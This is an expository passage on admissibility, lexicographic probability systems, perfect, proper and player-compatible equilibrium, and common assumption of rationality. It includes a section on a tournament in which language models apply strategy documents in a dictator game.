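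Considering every opponent strategy (full support) matters only when payoffs tie exactly. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that for all payoff tables except a negligible set (generic payoffs), an action weakly dominated by a mixture of other actions is also strictly dominated. An agent maximising expected utility avoids such an action under any belief, even one that ignores most of the opponent's strategies. Games played in stages are a large exception because complete plans in them often tie.

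The list is more useful when agents reason about one another, because it lets them trust an opponent's rationality without ruling anything out. Dekel et al. (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, attribute its appeal to this. With an ordinary full-support prior, an agent can be only nearly certain that an opponent is rational. Börgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, studied finite games in which it is approximately common knowledge that everyone maximises expected utility with such priors. In these games, players may choose any strategy that survives one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones.

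### Infinitely many actions

The converse can fail when the agent has infinitely many actions. Kambhampati points to a 2026 example by Cheng and Börgers in which it fails even though payoffs vary continuously and the set of options is compact, meaning roughly that it is bounded and includes its limits.

An LPS can permit an admissible action that every ordinary full-support prior excludes. For example, suppose an agent chooses a guard's strength $g$ between 0 and 1, and its payoff is $10-g^2$ if the other agent complies and $6g$ if the other agent errs. Setting $g=0$ is admissible because every other setting does worse against Comply. But for any positive error probability $p$, the best strength is $3p/(1-p)$, or 1 if that is smaller, which is always positive. So no full-support prior makes $g=0$ a best response, but the LPS (Comply; Err) does.

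The choice of $g$ matters little when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the best $g$ is about 0.03 and improves on $g=0$ by less than 0.001. At 20 per cent, the best $g$ is 0.75 and the improvement is 0.45.

Admissibility can also rule out better actions when the set of actions is not compact. This happens when the agent can make the loss from adding a fallback as small as it likes, but not zero. Every guarded action is then inadmissible, because a version with half the loss dominates it. Only Direct remains, even though at any positive error rate a guarded action with a small enough loss does better.

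Limits also cause problems in auctions. Suppose a bidder values an object at 10, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidding 10 never yields a gain, so bidding 9 weakly dominates it. But if any amount is a possible bid, the bids 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on are all undominated, so a sequence of admissible bids approaches an inadmissible one. *Monotone Equilibrium, Admissibility and Perfection* (2025) analyses auctions using "limit undominated" strategies, which include limits of undominated strategies.

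### Infinitely many opponent strategies

If the opponent's strategies can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, a prior can give them probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every strategy then has positive probability, and the earlier proof still works as long as expected payoffs are finite. An agent can use the same method to put a prior over all the computer programs an opponent might run in a repeated game.

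If the opponent can choose any number between 0 and 1, no prior gives every choice positive probability, because the probabilities of enough choices would add up to more than 1. A finite list of priors can't cover every choice either. The usual substitute is to require positive probability for every interval, however short, but this no longer guarantees admissibility. Suppose two actions have the same payoff unless the opponent chooses exactly 0.5, when one does better. They have equal expected payoffs under a uniform prior, so the agent may choose the dominated one. Continuous payoffs would prevent this, because an advantage at 0.5 would extend to nearby numbers, but payoffs in an auction jump when one bid passes another.

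Cheng and Börgers find a similar failure outside games. Their decision-maker chooses among lotteries that can pay any amount in an interval, and is uncertain about a utility function rather than an opponent's strategy. In the finite case, full-support priors are the interior points of the set of beliefs. The set of utility functions in this example has no interior points, so no lottery, dominated or undominated, is optimal at an interior point.

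They also show that an action that is never optimal may still not be strictly dominated if the set of situations is missing part of its boundary. In their example, three actions have payoffs $y_1$, $y_2$ and 0, and the agent knows only that the pair $(y_1,y_2)$ lies in a certain region. At every point of the region, at least one of $y_1$ and $y_2$ is positive, so the third action is never best. But no mixture of the first two strictly dominates it, because a fair coin toss between them has an expected payoff of exactly 0 along one edge, and any other mixture has a negative expected payoff near one of two corners. The coin toss does weakly dominate the third action, so admissibility still excludes it.

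Leonard Savage's axioms for expected utility allow probabilities that do not add up over infinite collections of events. The essay *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* cites an example by Stinchcombe (1997) in which an agent with such probabilities is indifferent between an act and another that does better in every state. The same indifference arises with Halpern's random whole number if each number has probability zero instead of an infinitesimal probability. An act that pays $1/n$ when the number is $n$ pays something in every state, but its expected payoff is zero, because only finitely many numbers pay more than any given positive amount, and together they have probability zero. The agent is therefore indifferent between this act and receiving nothing.

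Infinitesimal probabilities offer one repair, and statisticians have tried them on problems where the unknown quantity is continuous. In *On extended admissible procedures and their nonstandard Bayes risk*, Haosui Duanmu and Daniel Roy (2021) study procedures that are extended admissible, meaning that no rival has lower risk everywhere by some fixed margin. They prove that a procedure with finite risk is extended admissible exactly when its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the minimum under some prior that may use infinitesimals. The theorem holds for any statistical model, but extended admissibility is too weak to rule out the kind of mistake that admissibility was meant to prevent. Direct is extended admissible even when Guarded weakly dominates it, because Guarded has no advantage when the other agent complies.

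### The dispute over regularity

*Regularity*, or strict coherence, is the philosophers' term for the requirement that every possibility get positive probability. Abner Shimony's classic 1955 argument for it uses bets. An agent that gives Err probability zero sees no harm in a bet that costs it 1 if the other agent errs and pays nothing otherwise. The agent can lose by accepting but cannot win, so declining weakly dominates accepting. The case for regularity is therefore close to the case for admissibility.

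Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that regularity fails for infinite sequences, even with infinitesimals. Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever. The probability that every toss lands heads is half the probability that every toss from the second onwards does. But a sequence that starts one toss later is still an infinite sequence of fair tosses, so the two probabilities should be equal, which is possible only if both are zero. Defenders of infinitesimals deny that the two events must have the same probability, since the first is strictly contained in the second. Alexander Pruss proved in 2013 that, whatever range of numbers one allows as probabilities, some set of possibilities is too large for each to have a positive probability.

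Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, questions the need for such numbers. An agent can give an event probability zero and still treat it as possible, because its model contains a list of possible events as well as the probabilities. On this view, an agent can refuse Shimony's bet by checking directly for dominance.

That answer seems right for finite games, where discarding dominated actions always leaves a best response. It is less convincing with infinitely many actions, because in the fallback example the dominance check removes every action that offers protection. These objections don't apply to an agent that faces finitely many opponent strategies, but it still has to decide which strategies to include.

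### Which strategies count as "every"

Guarded weakly dominates Direct when the other agent can only comply or err. If the other agent can also slack off whenever it notices a fallback, and doing so lowers Guarded's payoff to 8 while leaving Direct's at 10, then Guarded no longer dominates Direct and both are admissible. If the model instead includes only compliance, leaving out Err, the two actions have the same payoffs and neither dominates the other. An agent's full-support beliefs cover every strategy in its model, so any guarantee they give depends on which strategies the model includes.

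This dependence is most severe when agents can read each other's strategies. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies contests in which every entrant is a short document in ordinary language. One entrant, the dictator, has 60 units and either shares them equally with a recipient or takes them all. A large language model reads both documents and follows the dictator's to decide which. Every entrant meets every entrant, including itself, and each side plays both roles. Receiving $v$ units is worth $\ln(1+v)$, so over the two roles each side gets about 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If one takes and the other shares, the taker gets 7.54 and the sharer gets 3.43.

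Glass draws on documents that people submitted to his tournaments and others that he elicited from AI models. He reports one tournament in detail, with nine entrants, but doesn't say which came from people and which from models. Claude Opus 4.6 made the 81 decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with it on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78.

| Entrant | When it shares as dictator | Total payoff | Weakly dominated by |
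|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.06 | None |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators that don't share with defectors | 59.01 | None |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 | None |
| Conditional cooperator | With recipients that reciprocate | 56.30 | Cooperation coalition |
| Anti-exploiter | With recipients that seem cooperative | 55.62 | Mirror, Chivalry |
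| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.62 | Mirror, Chivalry |
| Intelligence | If the recipient's choice depends on whom it faces | 52.86 | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator |
| Generous | Always | 48.08 | Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability |
| Selfish | Never | 40.43 | Cooperation coalition |

Six of the nine entrants are weakly dominated, but none is strictly dominated. Exact ties are common because an encounter can have only four payoffs, so the table is far from generic.

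Everyone entering Selfish is a Nash equilibrium, because no entrant earns more against Selfish than the 4.11 that Selfish itself earns. Generous earns less, although Glass says that every entrant earns the same against Selfish. But an author who gives Mirror any positive probability, however small, does better to enter Cooperation coalition, which earns as much as Selfish against Selfish and 2.76 more against Mirror. Glass proves that, under any full-support belief over the pool, every weakly dominated entrant does worse than an entrant that dominates it.

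This disadvantage can be tiny, depending on the belief. Glass also computes equilibria in which authors choose imperfectly. Better strategies are more frequent, but every strategy has positive frequency, so beliefs always have full support. When authors respond sharply to payoffs, there are two stable equilibria. In one, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each make up a third of the field, although Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Conditional cooperator. Conditional cooperator does worse than Cooperation coalition only against four entrants, each with a frequency below 0.005, so its disadvantage is at most about 0.014 per encounter. In the other equilibrium, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability and Generous together make up half the field, and all three are weakly dominated. Nearly exact authors still choose these three strategies, although an exact maximiser with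 the same beliefs would avoid them.

Glass stresses that dominance holds relative to the pool. In his table of decisions, removing one document, Cooperation coalition, makes the unconditional defector, Selfish, admissible. Any mixture that dominated Selfish would have to match its 7.55 against Generous, so it could use only Conditional cooperator and Intelligence, the only other entrants that take from Generous. But both share with Chivalry, which takes from them, so they earn 3.43 against Chivalry while Selfish earns 4.11.

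Glass also points out that no strategy is weakly dominant over all possible documents, because for any document there could be another that recognises it exactly and responds to it alone. An opponent that shares only with Selfish gives it 7.55 and every other strategy at most 4.11, so no mixture of other strategies dominates Selfish. By the same reasoning, one can construct such an opponent for any document, so admissibility excludes no strategy when all possible documents are considered. The tournament rules ban such secret handshakes, but an agent outside a tournament would have to judge which opponents are plausible enough to include, and full support doesn't help with that judgement.

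The ties in the table also assume that the model applies each document without error. The three models differed on only five decisions, none of which involved Selfish. But if a model misapplied Cooperation coalition in one of every hundred encounters with Selfish and shared, Cooperation coalition would earn about 0.007 less against Selfish than Selfish earns against itself, so it would no longer weakly dominate Selfish. In a field of only Selfish and Mirror, an author would still do better with Cooperation coalition if Mirror made up more than about one in 400 entrants, but the author would need an estimate of the field to know whether it did.

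## Which errors are deemed likelier than others

Admissibility often leaves an agent with more than one action, and the choice then depends on which errors the agent ranks first. Suppose the other agent can go wrong by delaying or by blocking, and the agent has a different fallback for each:

| | Comply | Delay | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 6 |

A does better against Delay and B does better against Block, so both are admissible. With the list (Comply; Delay; Block), A has the vector (10, 6, 0) and B has (10, 0, 6), so the agent chooses A. With the list (Comply; Block; Delay), the vectors are swapped, so the agent chooses B. Both lists have full support. The agent can also put the two errors in a single distribution, with probability $q$ on Delay. The second entries are then $6q$ for A and $6(1-q)$ for B, and the agent chooses A if $q$ is above one half.

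Ranking one error strictly ahead of the other is a strong commitment. If B's payoff against Block were 6,000, an agent that ranks Delay first would still choose A. An agent that put both errors in one probability distribution would choose A only if it thought Delay more than a thousand times as likely as Block.

### Perfect and proper equilibrium

Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, allows almost any answer. In an $\varepsilon$-perfect equilibrium, every player uses every strategy with positive probability, but any strategy that is not a best response has a probability below $\varepsilon$. A perfect equilibrium is a limit of such combinations as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. It needs only one sequence of trembles to support it, and Selten did not restrict which errors the sequence makes likelier. (His definition makes every player tremble, while some later refinements let only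 the opponents tremble.)

Suppose the other agent gets 5 from complying, 4 from delaying and 1 from blocking, whether the agent chooses A or B. A with Comply is a perfect equilibrium, because it is supported by trembles that lead to Delay twice as often as to Block. B with Comply is also perfect, because it is supported by trembles that lead to Block twice as often as to Delay. Without Block, A would weakly dominate B, so B is acceptable only because the other agent has an option it should never take.

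Roger Myerson pointed out this kind of sensitivity in 1978 and proposed proper equilibrium, which makes costlier errors much rarer. In an $\varepsilon$-proper equilibrium, every strategy again has positive probability, and for any two strategies $s$ and $s'$ of the same player,

$$U(s)<U(s')\quad\text{implies}\quad \sigma(s)<\varepsilon\,\sigma(s'),$$

where $\sigma(s)$ is the probability that the player uses $s$. A proper equilibrium is a limit of these as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Blocking costs the other agent 4 and delaying costs it 1, so Block becomes infinitely less likely than Delay and only A survives. The size of the difference doesn't matter. If blocking paid 3.99 the answer would still be A, and if it paid 4.01 the answer would be B.

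Blume and colleagues translated perfect and proper equilibrium into ranked beliefs in their companion paper. They give each player a strategy and a lexicographic probability system (LPS). Each player's primary belief must match what the others play, and every action a player uses must be optimal under that player's LPS. These conditions yield exactly the Nash equilibria, because they don't restrict the later beliefs. In two-player games, adding full support yields exactly the perfect equilibria, which are the Nash equilibria in admissible strategies. Proper equilibrium also requires beliefs to *respect preferences*, which means that if the other player strictly prefers one action to another, the agent must consider the preferred action infinitely more likely.

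Their example shows how much this extra condition can change. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| M | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The game has three Nash equilibria, (T, L), (M, C) and (B, R). The last two are perfect, but (T, L) is not, because M weakly dominates T. In (M, C), player 1 expects C, against which M and B both yield 2. If player 1 ranks L as the next possibility, M is better than B because it yields 1 against L and B yields 0. Similarly, C is better than R for player 2 if player 2 ranks T as the next possibility after M.

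But T is a worse error than B for player 1, who gets 1 from T and 2 from B against C. A player 2 whose beliefs respect preferences must therefore deem B likelier than T. Against B, player 2 gets 3 from R and only 2 from C, so player 2 abandons C, and (M, C) is not proper. The players got only 2 at (M, C) because each guarded first against the other's worse error. Only (B, R) remains, and it gives both players 3.

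### Three or more players

When several agents deal with the same opponent, perfect equilibrium also requires them to agree about that opponent's errors. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose between A and B, and both depend on Charlie. Ann has the payoffs in the first table, and Bob has the same payoffs except that B gives him only 5 against Block. Among Charlie's possible errors, Ann ranks Delay first and chooses A, while Bob ranks Block first and chooses B. Both choices are admissible, and if Charlie's best action is to comply, the three form a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is not perfect, because A is a best response for Ann only if Charlie delays at least as often as he blocks, and B is a best response for Bob only if Charlie blocks at least 1.2 times as often as he delays.

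Perfect equilibrium also assumes that different players err independently. Suppose an agent has two opponents and chooses between X and Y:

| | Neither errs | One errs | Both err |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Y | 10 | 0 | 6 |

If the opponents err independently with small probabilities $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the probability of a single error is about $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, while that of a double error is only $\varepsilon_1\varepsilon_2$. X is then the better choice, so Y cannot be part of a perfect equilibrium. Y is still admissible, and an agent whose LPS ranks a double error as likelier than a single one will choose Y.

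That agent may be right. If each opponent errs independently 10 per cent of the time, exactly one errs 18 per cent of the time and both err 1 per cent of the time, so X is better by 1.02 on average. But if both rely on the same faulty forecast and always err together, still 10 per cent of the time, Y is better by 0.6 on average.

Blume and colleagues prove that with more than two players, full support alone yields the Nash equilibria in admissible strategies, which include the choices of Ann, Bob and Charlie. Perfect equilibrium also requires that all the players' beliefs come from one common LPS over everybody's actions, and that this LPS satisfy the strongest form of independence, in which joint infinitesimal probabilities are products. If beliefs also respect preferences, the result is proper equilibrium. They call this form of independence a stringent requirement that may not be wholly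 compelling, and report that their weaker axiom on preferences allows equilibria that are not proper.

### Why agents would share a ranking

Bach and Cabessa (2023), in *Lexicographic agreeing to disagree and perfect equilibrium*, ask what players would have to believe about one another for perfect equilibrium to result. They start from Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that two agents with the same prior but different private information must have equal updated beliefs if those beliefs are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both agents know the beliefs, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

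With lexicographic beliefs, the theorem guarantees agreement only on the primary belief. Bach and Cabessa give the example of merchants waiting for a ship, who may have to agree on how ordinary weather will affect its arrival but can openly disagree about the remoter possibility of a pirate attack. Such disagreement can arise because agents with different private information may discard different distributions from their lists. Bach and Cabessa restore agreement at every level by adding a condition they call mutual absolute continuity. Roughly, each distribution in the common prior must give positive probability to all of the agents' private information or to none of it.

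The result for games uses these agreement theorems to derive the shared and independent beliefs that perfect equilibrium requires. A player's conjecture is its ranked list of beliefs about the others' actions, and a cautious player has a conjecture with full support. Perfect equilibrium follows if every player's primary belief is that the others are cautious and rational, and the conjectures are common knowledge. With two players, it is enough that each knows the other's conjecture.

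These conditions are demanding for agents that have just met, since each must know how the others rank even the errors that nobody expects. They also do not determine the choice between A and B, because either ranking of Delay and Block satisfies them if the agent's ranking is common knowledge.

### Errors as experiments

Learners often take actions that look like mistakes to find out what will happen. In *Player-Compatible Learning and Player-Compatible Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and He (2017) treat trembles as such experiments and ask which players would experiment more. Proper equilibrium can't be used to determine this because it only compares errors among one player's strategies.

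In the main example, a restaurant buys high-quality or low-quality ingredients while a food critic and an ordinary diner each choose to visit or stay at home. The restaurant earns 2 per customer with low quality and 1 with high quality. If the critic comes, her review adds 2.5 to the restaurant's payoff for high quality and subtracts 2.5 for low quality. Staying at home is worth 0 to a customer, a low-quality meal less than −1, and a high-quality meal more than 0.5. The critic gets an extra 1 for writing a review, and each customer loses 0.5 if both come.

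In one equilibrium the restaurant buys low quality and both customers stay at home. The restaurant's choice then depends entirely on who is likelier to turn up unexpectedly. If the critic comes with probability $c$ and the diner independently with probability $d$, high quality is better by

$$4c(1-d)-d(1-c)+3cd=4c-d.$$

So the restaurant prefers low quality if it thinks the diner is more than four times as likely to come. Perfect and proper equilibrium both allow that belief.

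Fudenberg and He rule it out by comparing the customers' incentives. They call one player *more compatible* with a strategy than another player is with a corresponding strategy if, whenever the second player's strategy is optimal, the first player's is strictly optimal against the same behaviour from everyone else. Even in a crowded restaurant, a visit is worth at least 0.5 more to the critic than a visit to an empty one is to the diner, so the critic is more compatible with visiting. A *player-compatible equilibrium* is a perfect equilibrium supported by trembles in which the more compatible player trembles at least as often. Here $c$ must be at least $d$, so $4c-d$ is positive and the restaurant buys high quality.

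The prediction does not depend on visits being rare. Since $4c-d$ is exact, high quality is still better if the critic comes 20 per cent of the time and the diner 10 per cent. The concept also doesn't require either visit to be infinitely more likely than the other, so both can belong to the same level of the restaurant's LPS.

Fudenberg and He derive the inequality from a model of learning. Each learner keeps one role for a lifetime of random length and faces a fixed distribution of behaviour. It gives each strategy a score based only on the periods in which it used that strategy, and plays the strategy with the highest score. If $\gamma$ is the chance of surviving from one period to the next, the frequency of strategy $s$ over a lifetime is

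$$\phi(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\Pr(X_t=s),$$

where $X_t$ is the strategy in period $t$. They prove that the more compatible role uses its strategy at least as often when learners in both roles have the same lifespan and start with the same beliefs. The proof covers optimal Bayesian experimentation and a simpler rule, weighted fictitious play, in which learners respond to a weighted count of what others have done. It applies to games in which a strategy reveals everything that matters for its own payoff and nothing about other strategies. A customer who could learn about the food while staying at home would violate that condition.

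The proof compares how often two roles experiment, but it does not show that the restaurant will learn to respond correctly to those experiments. *Player-Compatible Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and He, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, discusses a three-player game in which such learning can fail. The first two players can each end the game or pass, and player 3 moves only if both pass. If player 1 passes only as an occasional experiment, player 2 may move too rarely for testing player 3 to be worthwhile. Both can then keep ending the game even though the result is not a perfect equilibrium.

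Experimentation also gives no ranking of Delay and Block. Fudenberg and He show that in two-player games without strictly dominated strategies, every perfect equilibrium is player-compatible. In the example with A and B, Delay and Block are both strictly dominated for the other agent. A learner that knows its own payoffs would try neither unless the attempt taught it something useful, so if such an agent blocks, it probably isn't experimenting.

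### Errors as evidence of limited reasoning

Selten's trembles are slips of the hand, which carry no information about what the player will do next. Panov (2014), in *A Theory of “Interspection” in Games*, assumes instead that players never slip, so a surprising move is evidence that the player reasons less well than expected. He assigns players to levels. A level-0 player may do anything. A level-1 player chooses a best response to some full-support LPS over the others' strategies, without asking how they reason. Players at higher levels also take into account how players at lower levels choose. Under an added condition that Panov calls *respect*, each player considers the others infinitely more likely to reason at higher levels than at lower ones.

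This can reverse the response to a surprise. In a game that Panov takes from Myerson, player 1 can end the game or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 can stop or continue, and if player 2 continues, both move at once. Player 1 chooses x or y and player 2 chooses X or Y:

| Player 1's plan | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues with X | Player 2 continues with Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the game | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
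| Pass, then x | 2, 7 | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Pass, then y | 2, 7 | 1, 0 | 1, 8 |

Player 1 should end the game, but suppose it passes. If player 2 thinks this was a slip, it expects player 1 to play sensibly from then on. Y is always better than X for player 2, and y is player 1's best response to Y, so player 2 continues and expects a payoff of 8.

In Panov's theory, player 2 asks what kind of player would pass on purpose. Ending the game weakly dominates "pass, then y", so even a level-1 player would not plan that. But a level-1 player might plan "pass, then x" in the hope of getting 9, because it hasn't worked out that player 2 will never choose X. Player 2 therefore expects x. Continuing would then give player 2 at most 1, so it stops and gets 7.

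Under both theories, player 2's primary belief is that player 1 will end the game. The theories differ in whether "pass, then y" or "pass, then x" is the next most likely. Proper equilibrium ranks "pass, then y" next, as the slip theory does, because that error lowers player 1's expected payoff less whenever there is some chance that player 2 will continue with Y.

Neither ranking is safe in general. If a fraction $q$ of the players who pass intend to play x, continuing with Y is worth $8-7q$ to player 2 and stopping is worth 7, so stopping is better when $q$ is above 1/7. Player 2 loses only 1 if it mistakes a slip for naivety, but 6 if it mistakes naivety for a slip. A slip is also no evidence about whether player 1 will pass again in later encounters, whereas a player that passed because it reasons poorly may well do so.

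### What a wrong ranking costs

Each theory of errors can mislead an agent if the other agent's mistakes have a different cause from the one the theory assumes. Suppose the other agent complies 80 per cent of the time, delays 2 per cent and blocks 18 per cent, perhaps because it often misreads its instructions. Blocking hurts the other agent more than delaying does, so an agent that follows the logic of proper equilibrium treats Delay as the likelier error and chooses A. A yields 8.12 on average and B yields 9.08, so this choice lowers the agent's average payoff by more than a tenth.

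It would even have done better with an inadmissible action. Suppose C yields 10 against Comply, 0 against Delay and 5 against Block. B weakly dominates C, so no agent with a full-support LPS would choose C when B is available. Yet C averages 8.9, which is 0.78 more than A. Although A is admissible, it does badly against this agent's usual error.

The loss from a wrong ranking grows with the error rate. If Delay has probability $d$ and Block has probability $b$, choosing the wrong fallback loses $6|d-b|$ per encounter. If errors occur in one encounter in a thousand, the loss is at most 0.006, so the ranking hardly matters. If they occur in one encounter in five, the loss can reach 1.2.

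An agent with data on past errors can put Delay and Block in the same distribution, weighted by how often each has occurred, instead of ranking one strictly above the other. With the rates above, Delay gets probability 0.1 and Block 0.9, so the second entries are 0.6 for A and 5.4 for B, and the agent chooses B. It needs only the relative frequency of the two errors because A and B have the same payoff against Comply. If those payoffs differed, it would also need the overall error rate.

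## Trusting others to be rational without ruling out their errors

An agent with records of past errors can rank them by how often they occurred. Without records, it may have to judge which actions a sensible opponent would have reason to take and rank those first. This raises Larry Samuelson's dilemma again, in which caution seems to conflict with trusting the opponent to be rational.

### Samuelson's example

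Brandenburger and colleagues set out the dilemma in a game between Ann, who chooses U or D, and Bob, who chooses L or R. These payoffs fit their account, with Ann's first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

For Bob, L weakly dominates R, so he plays L if he is cautious. Ann's best action is U against L and D against R, so she has to decide what weight to give R.

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) explain in *Supplement to “Admissibility in Games”* why Samuelson's own theory has no solution for this game. Samuelson required each player to allow for every strategy that could be optimal for the other. Suppose the solution is that Ann plays only U. Bob does equally well with L and R against U, so Ann must allow for both. But then D could be optimal for her, so Bob must allow for D, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that the solution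 includes D. Then Bob plays L and Ann's best response is U, so the solution excludes D, which is again a contradiction.

An LPS removes the contradiction. If Ann's list is (L; R), U has the vector (1, 0) and D has (0, 1), so she plays U. She has allowed for R, but it can't outweigh L. If Bob's list is (U; D), L has (1, 1) and R has (1, 0), so he plays L.

It is less clear that Ann still believes Bob is rational. In the strict sense, an agent believes an event if its preferences don't depend on what would happen if the event did not occur. Ann's preferences fail this test, because she would prefer D if Bob played R. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore use a weaker attitude, which they call *assumption*.

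### Assumption

An agent assumes an event $E$ if its preferences given $E$ settle its preferences overall. Whenever it strictly prefers one act to another on condition that $E$ is true, it must also prefer that act without the condition. Every part of $E$ must also be able to affect some preference, since otherwise the first requirement could hold trivially. For a full-support LPS with disjoint supports over finitely many possibilities, this means that there is a level $j$ with

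$$\mu_k(E)=1\ \text{for all }k\le j\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_k(E)=0\ \text{for all }k>j.$$

The agent considers every way $E$ can be true before considering any way it can be false. Ann's list (L; R) meets this condition for the event that Bob plays L.

With infinitely many possibilities, the agent could satisfy both equations and still neglect part of $E$. In an example from the supplement, Bob's types form a continuum, and the action C is rational for only one of them. Ann's first distribution covers rational ways of playing L, and her second covers C and R but gives that type probability zero. She is confident that Bob is rational, yet she never considers that he might rationally play C. Brandenburger and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every non-empty overlap between $E$ and an open set get positive probability in at least one distribution in the list.

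An agent may assume an event without assuming a broader event that contains it, which can't happen with ordinary belief. Take the choice between fallback A, which helps against Delay, and fallback B, which helps against Block. Suppose the agent's first distribution is certain of Comply and its second splits evenly between Delay and Block. The agent assumes Comply but not "Comply or Delay". Given that Block won't happen, it prefers A, by 6 to 0 in the second distribution. Assuming "Comply or Delay" would require it to prefer A without that information too, but then the fallbacks tie at 3 each.

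### Types and levels of reasoning

Whether Bob is rational depends on his beliefs as well as his strategy, so Ann needs beliefs about his beliefs. Game theorists represent these with *types*. Each of Ann's types has an LPS over Bob's strategy-type pairs, and each of Bob's types has one over Ann's. Each of Ann's types therefore encodes what she thinks Bob will do, what she thinks he thinks she will do, and so on. A *type structure* lists each player's possible types.

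Brandenburger and colleagues call a combination of strategy and type rational if the type's LPS has full support and the strategy is optimal under it. A player can thus be irrational by choosing badly, or by choosing well after ruling something out. Let $R^a_1$ and $R^b_1$ be the rational combinations for Ann and Bob. Further levels follow from

$$R^a_{m+1}=R^a_m\cap\{\text{combinations whose type assumes }R^b_m\},$$

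and likewise for Bob. At the second level, Ann is rational and assumes that Bob is rational. At the third, she also assumes that Bob is rational and assumes that she is. The definition keeps every earlier requirement because assuming the narrower event doesn't guarantee assuming the broader one. If both players satisfy all the levels, there is *rationality and common assumption of rationality*.

### An entry game

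How far the players reason makes a large difference in a game from *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, by Emiliano Catonini and Nicodemo De Vito. Ann can stay out, which gives both players 2, or go in. If she goes in, they choose X or Y simultaneously, and both get nothing unless they match. Ann does better if they match on X, and Bob if they match on Y:

| | Bob plays X | Bob plays Y |
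|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| In-X | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In-Y | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Iterated admissibility deletes all the weakly dominated strategies of both players, then repeats on the reduced game. The first round deletes In-Y, because Out gives Ann more whatever Bob does. Against Ann's remaining strategies, Out and In-X, Bob's X weakly dominates Y, so the second round deletes Y. Ann then gets 3 from In-X and 2 from Out, so the third round deletes Out, leaving only In-X for Ann and X for Bob. Informally, Ann would give up a sure 2 only if she hoped for 3, so if she goes in, Bob should expect her to play X.

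Common assumption of rationality alone doesn't lead to this outcome. Suppose each player has only one possible type. Ann's type has the list (Y; X), so Out is optimal for her. Bob's type has the list (Out; In-Y; In-X). X and Y do equally well for him against Out, and Y does better against In-Y, so he plays Y. Each assumes that the other is rational, each assumes that the other assumes this, and so on at every level. In-X and In-Y are both irrational for Ann's only type, so Bob may rank them in either order.

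If we add a type of Ann with the list (X; Y), In-X is optimal for that type, so In-X can be rational. In-Y cannot be rational for any type. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must therefore rank In-X ahead of In-Y, which makes X his only optimal strategy. If Ann assumes that he reasons this way, she plays In-X. Brandenburger and colleagues give the same kind of argument for a similar game.

Their first theorem shows that, in any type structure, the strategies players may use under rationality and common assumption of rationality form a *self-admissible set*, and that every self-admissible set arises from some type structure. Such a set contains some strategies for each player and meets three conditions. First, each strategy must be admissible in the whole game. Second, it must be admissible when the other player is limited to strategies in the set. Third, if a mixture gives a player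 exactly the same payoffs as a strategy in the set, the strategies in the mixture must also belong to the set. They are optimal whenever the original strategy is, so an opponent who assumes rationality has to allow for them.

The entry game has three non-empty self-admissible sets: Out with Y, Out with either X or Y, and In-X with X. The first two don't overlap with the result of iterated admissibility. Brandenburger and colleagues treat a limited type structure as the context of a game, which reflects the players' past experience. In a population where players in Ann's role have always expected Y and stayed out, Bob's plan to play Y has never been tested.

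Their second theorem removes the dependence on context by assuming a complete type structure, one that contains a type for every full-support LPS and at least one type without full support. In such a structure, rationality plus $m$ levels of assumption yields exactly the strategies that survive $m+1$ rounds of deletion. The entry game needs three rounds, so two levels of assumption are enough.

### The impossibility theorem

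Common assumption of rationality doesn't yield iterated admissibility in every finite game, even though the elimination always ends after finitely many rounds, because the assumption often can't hold at all. Brandenburger and colleagues proved that if a type structure is complete and also continuous, meaning that similar types have similar beliefs, no combination of strategies and types satisfies every level of the assumption. The only exception is a game in which neither player's choice ever affects their own payoff.

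An LPS contains only finitely many distributions. To assume that Bob is rational, Ann must put all his rational combinations before the irrational ones. To assume also that he assumes her rationality, she must divide the rational combinations again, and so on for each further level. In a complete continuous structure, every level excludes a substantial set of Bob's types, so each division needs another distribution, and no finite list can accommodate them all. Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that an infinite list with a first distribution wouldn't help either, because the successive divisions move towards the front.

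The theorem matters little for an agent playing a known finite game, because the agent can stop at the level that produces the last deletion. It matters more for whether iterated admissibility has a single justification that covers every game.

### Replies to the impossibility theorem

Disjoint supports seemed a possible cause of the impossibility theorem, since Brandenburger and colleagues included them in their definition of an LPS. Dekel et al. dropped the requirement and worked out what it then means to assume an event. Later distributions may again put weight on the assumed event, but within it they must be linear combinations of the earlier ones, so they add nothing to the comparison of acts there. The characterisations of self-admissible sets and finite rounds of deletion still hold after this change, and so does the impossibility theorem.

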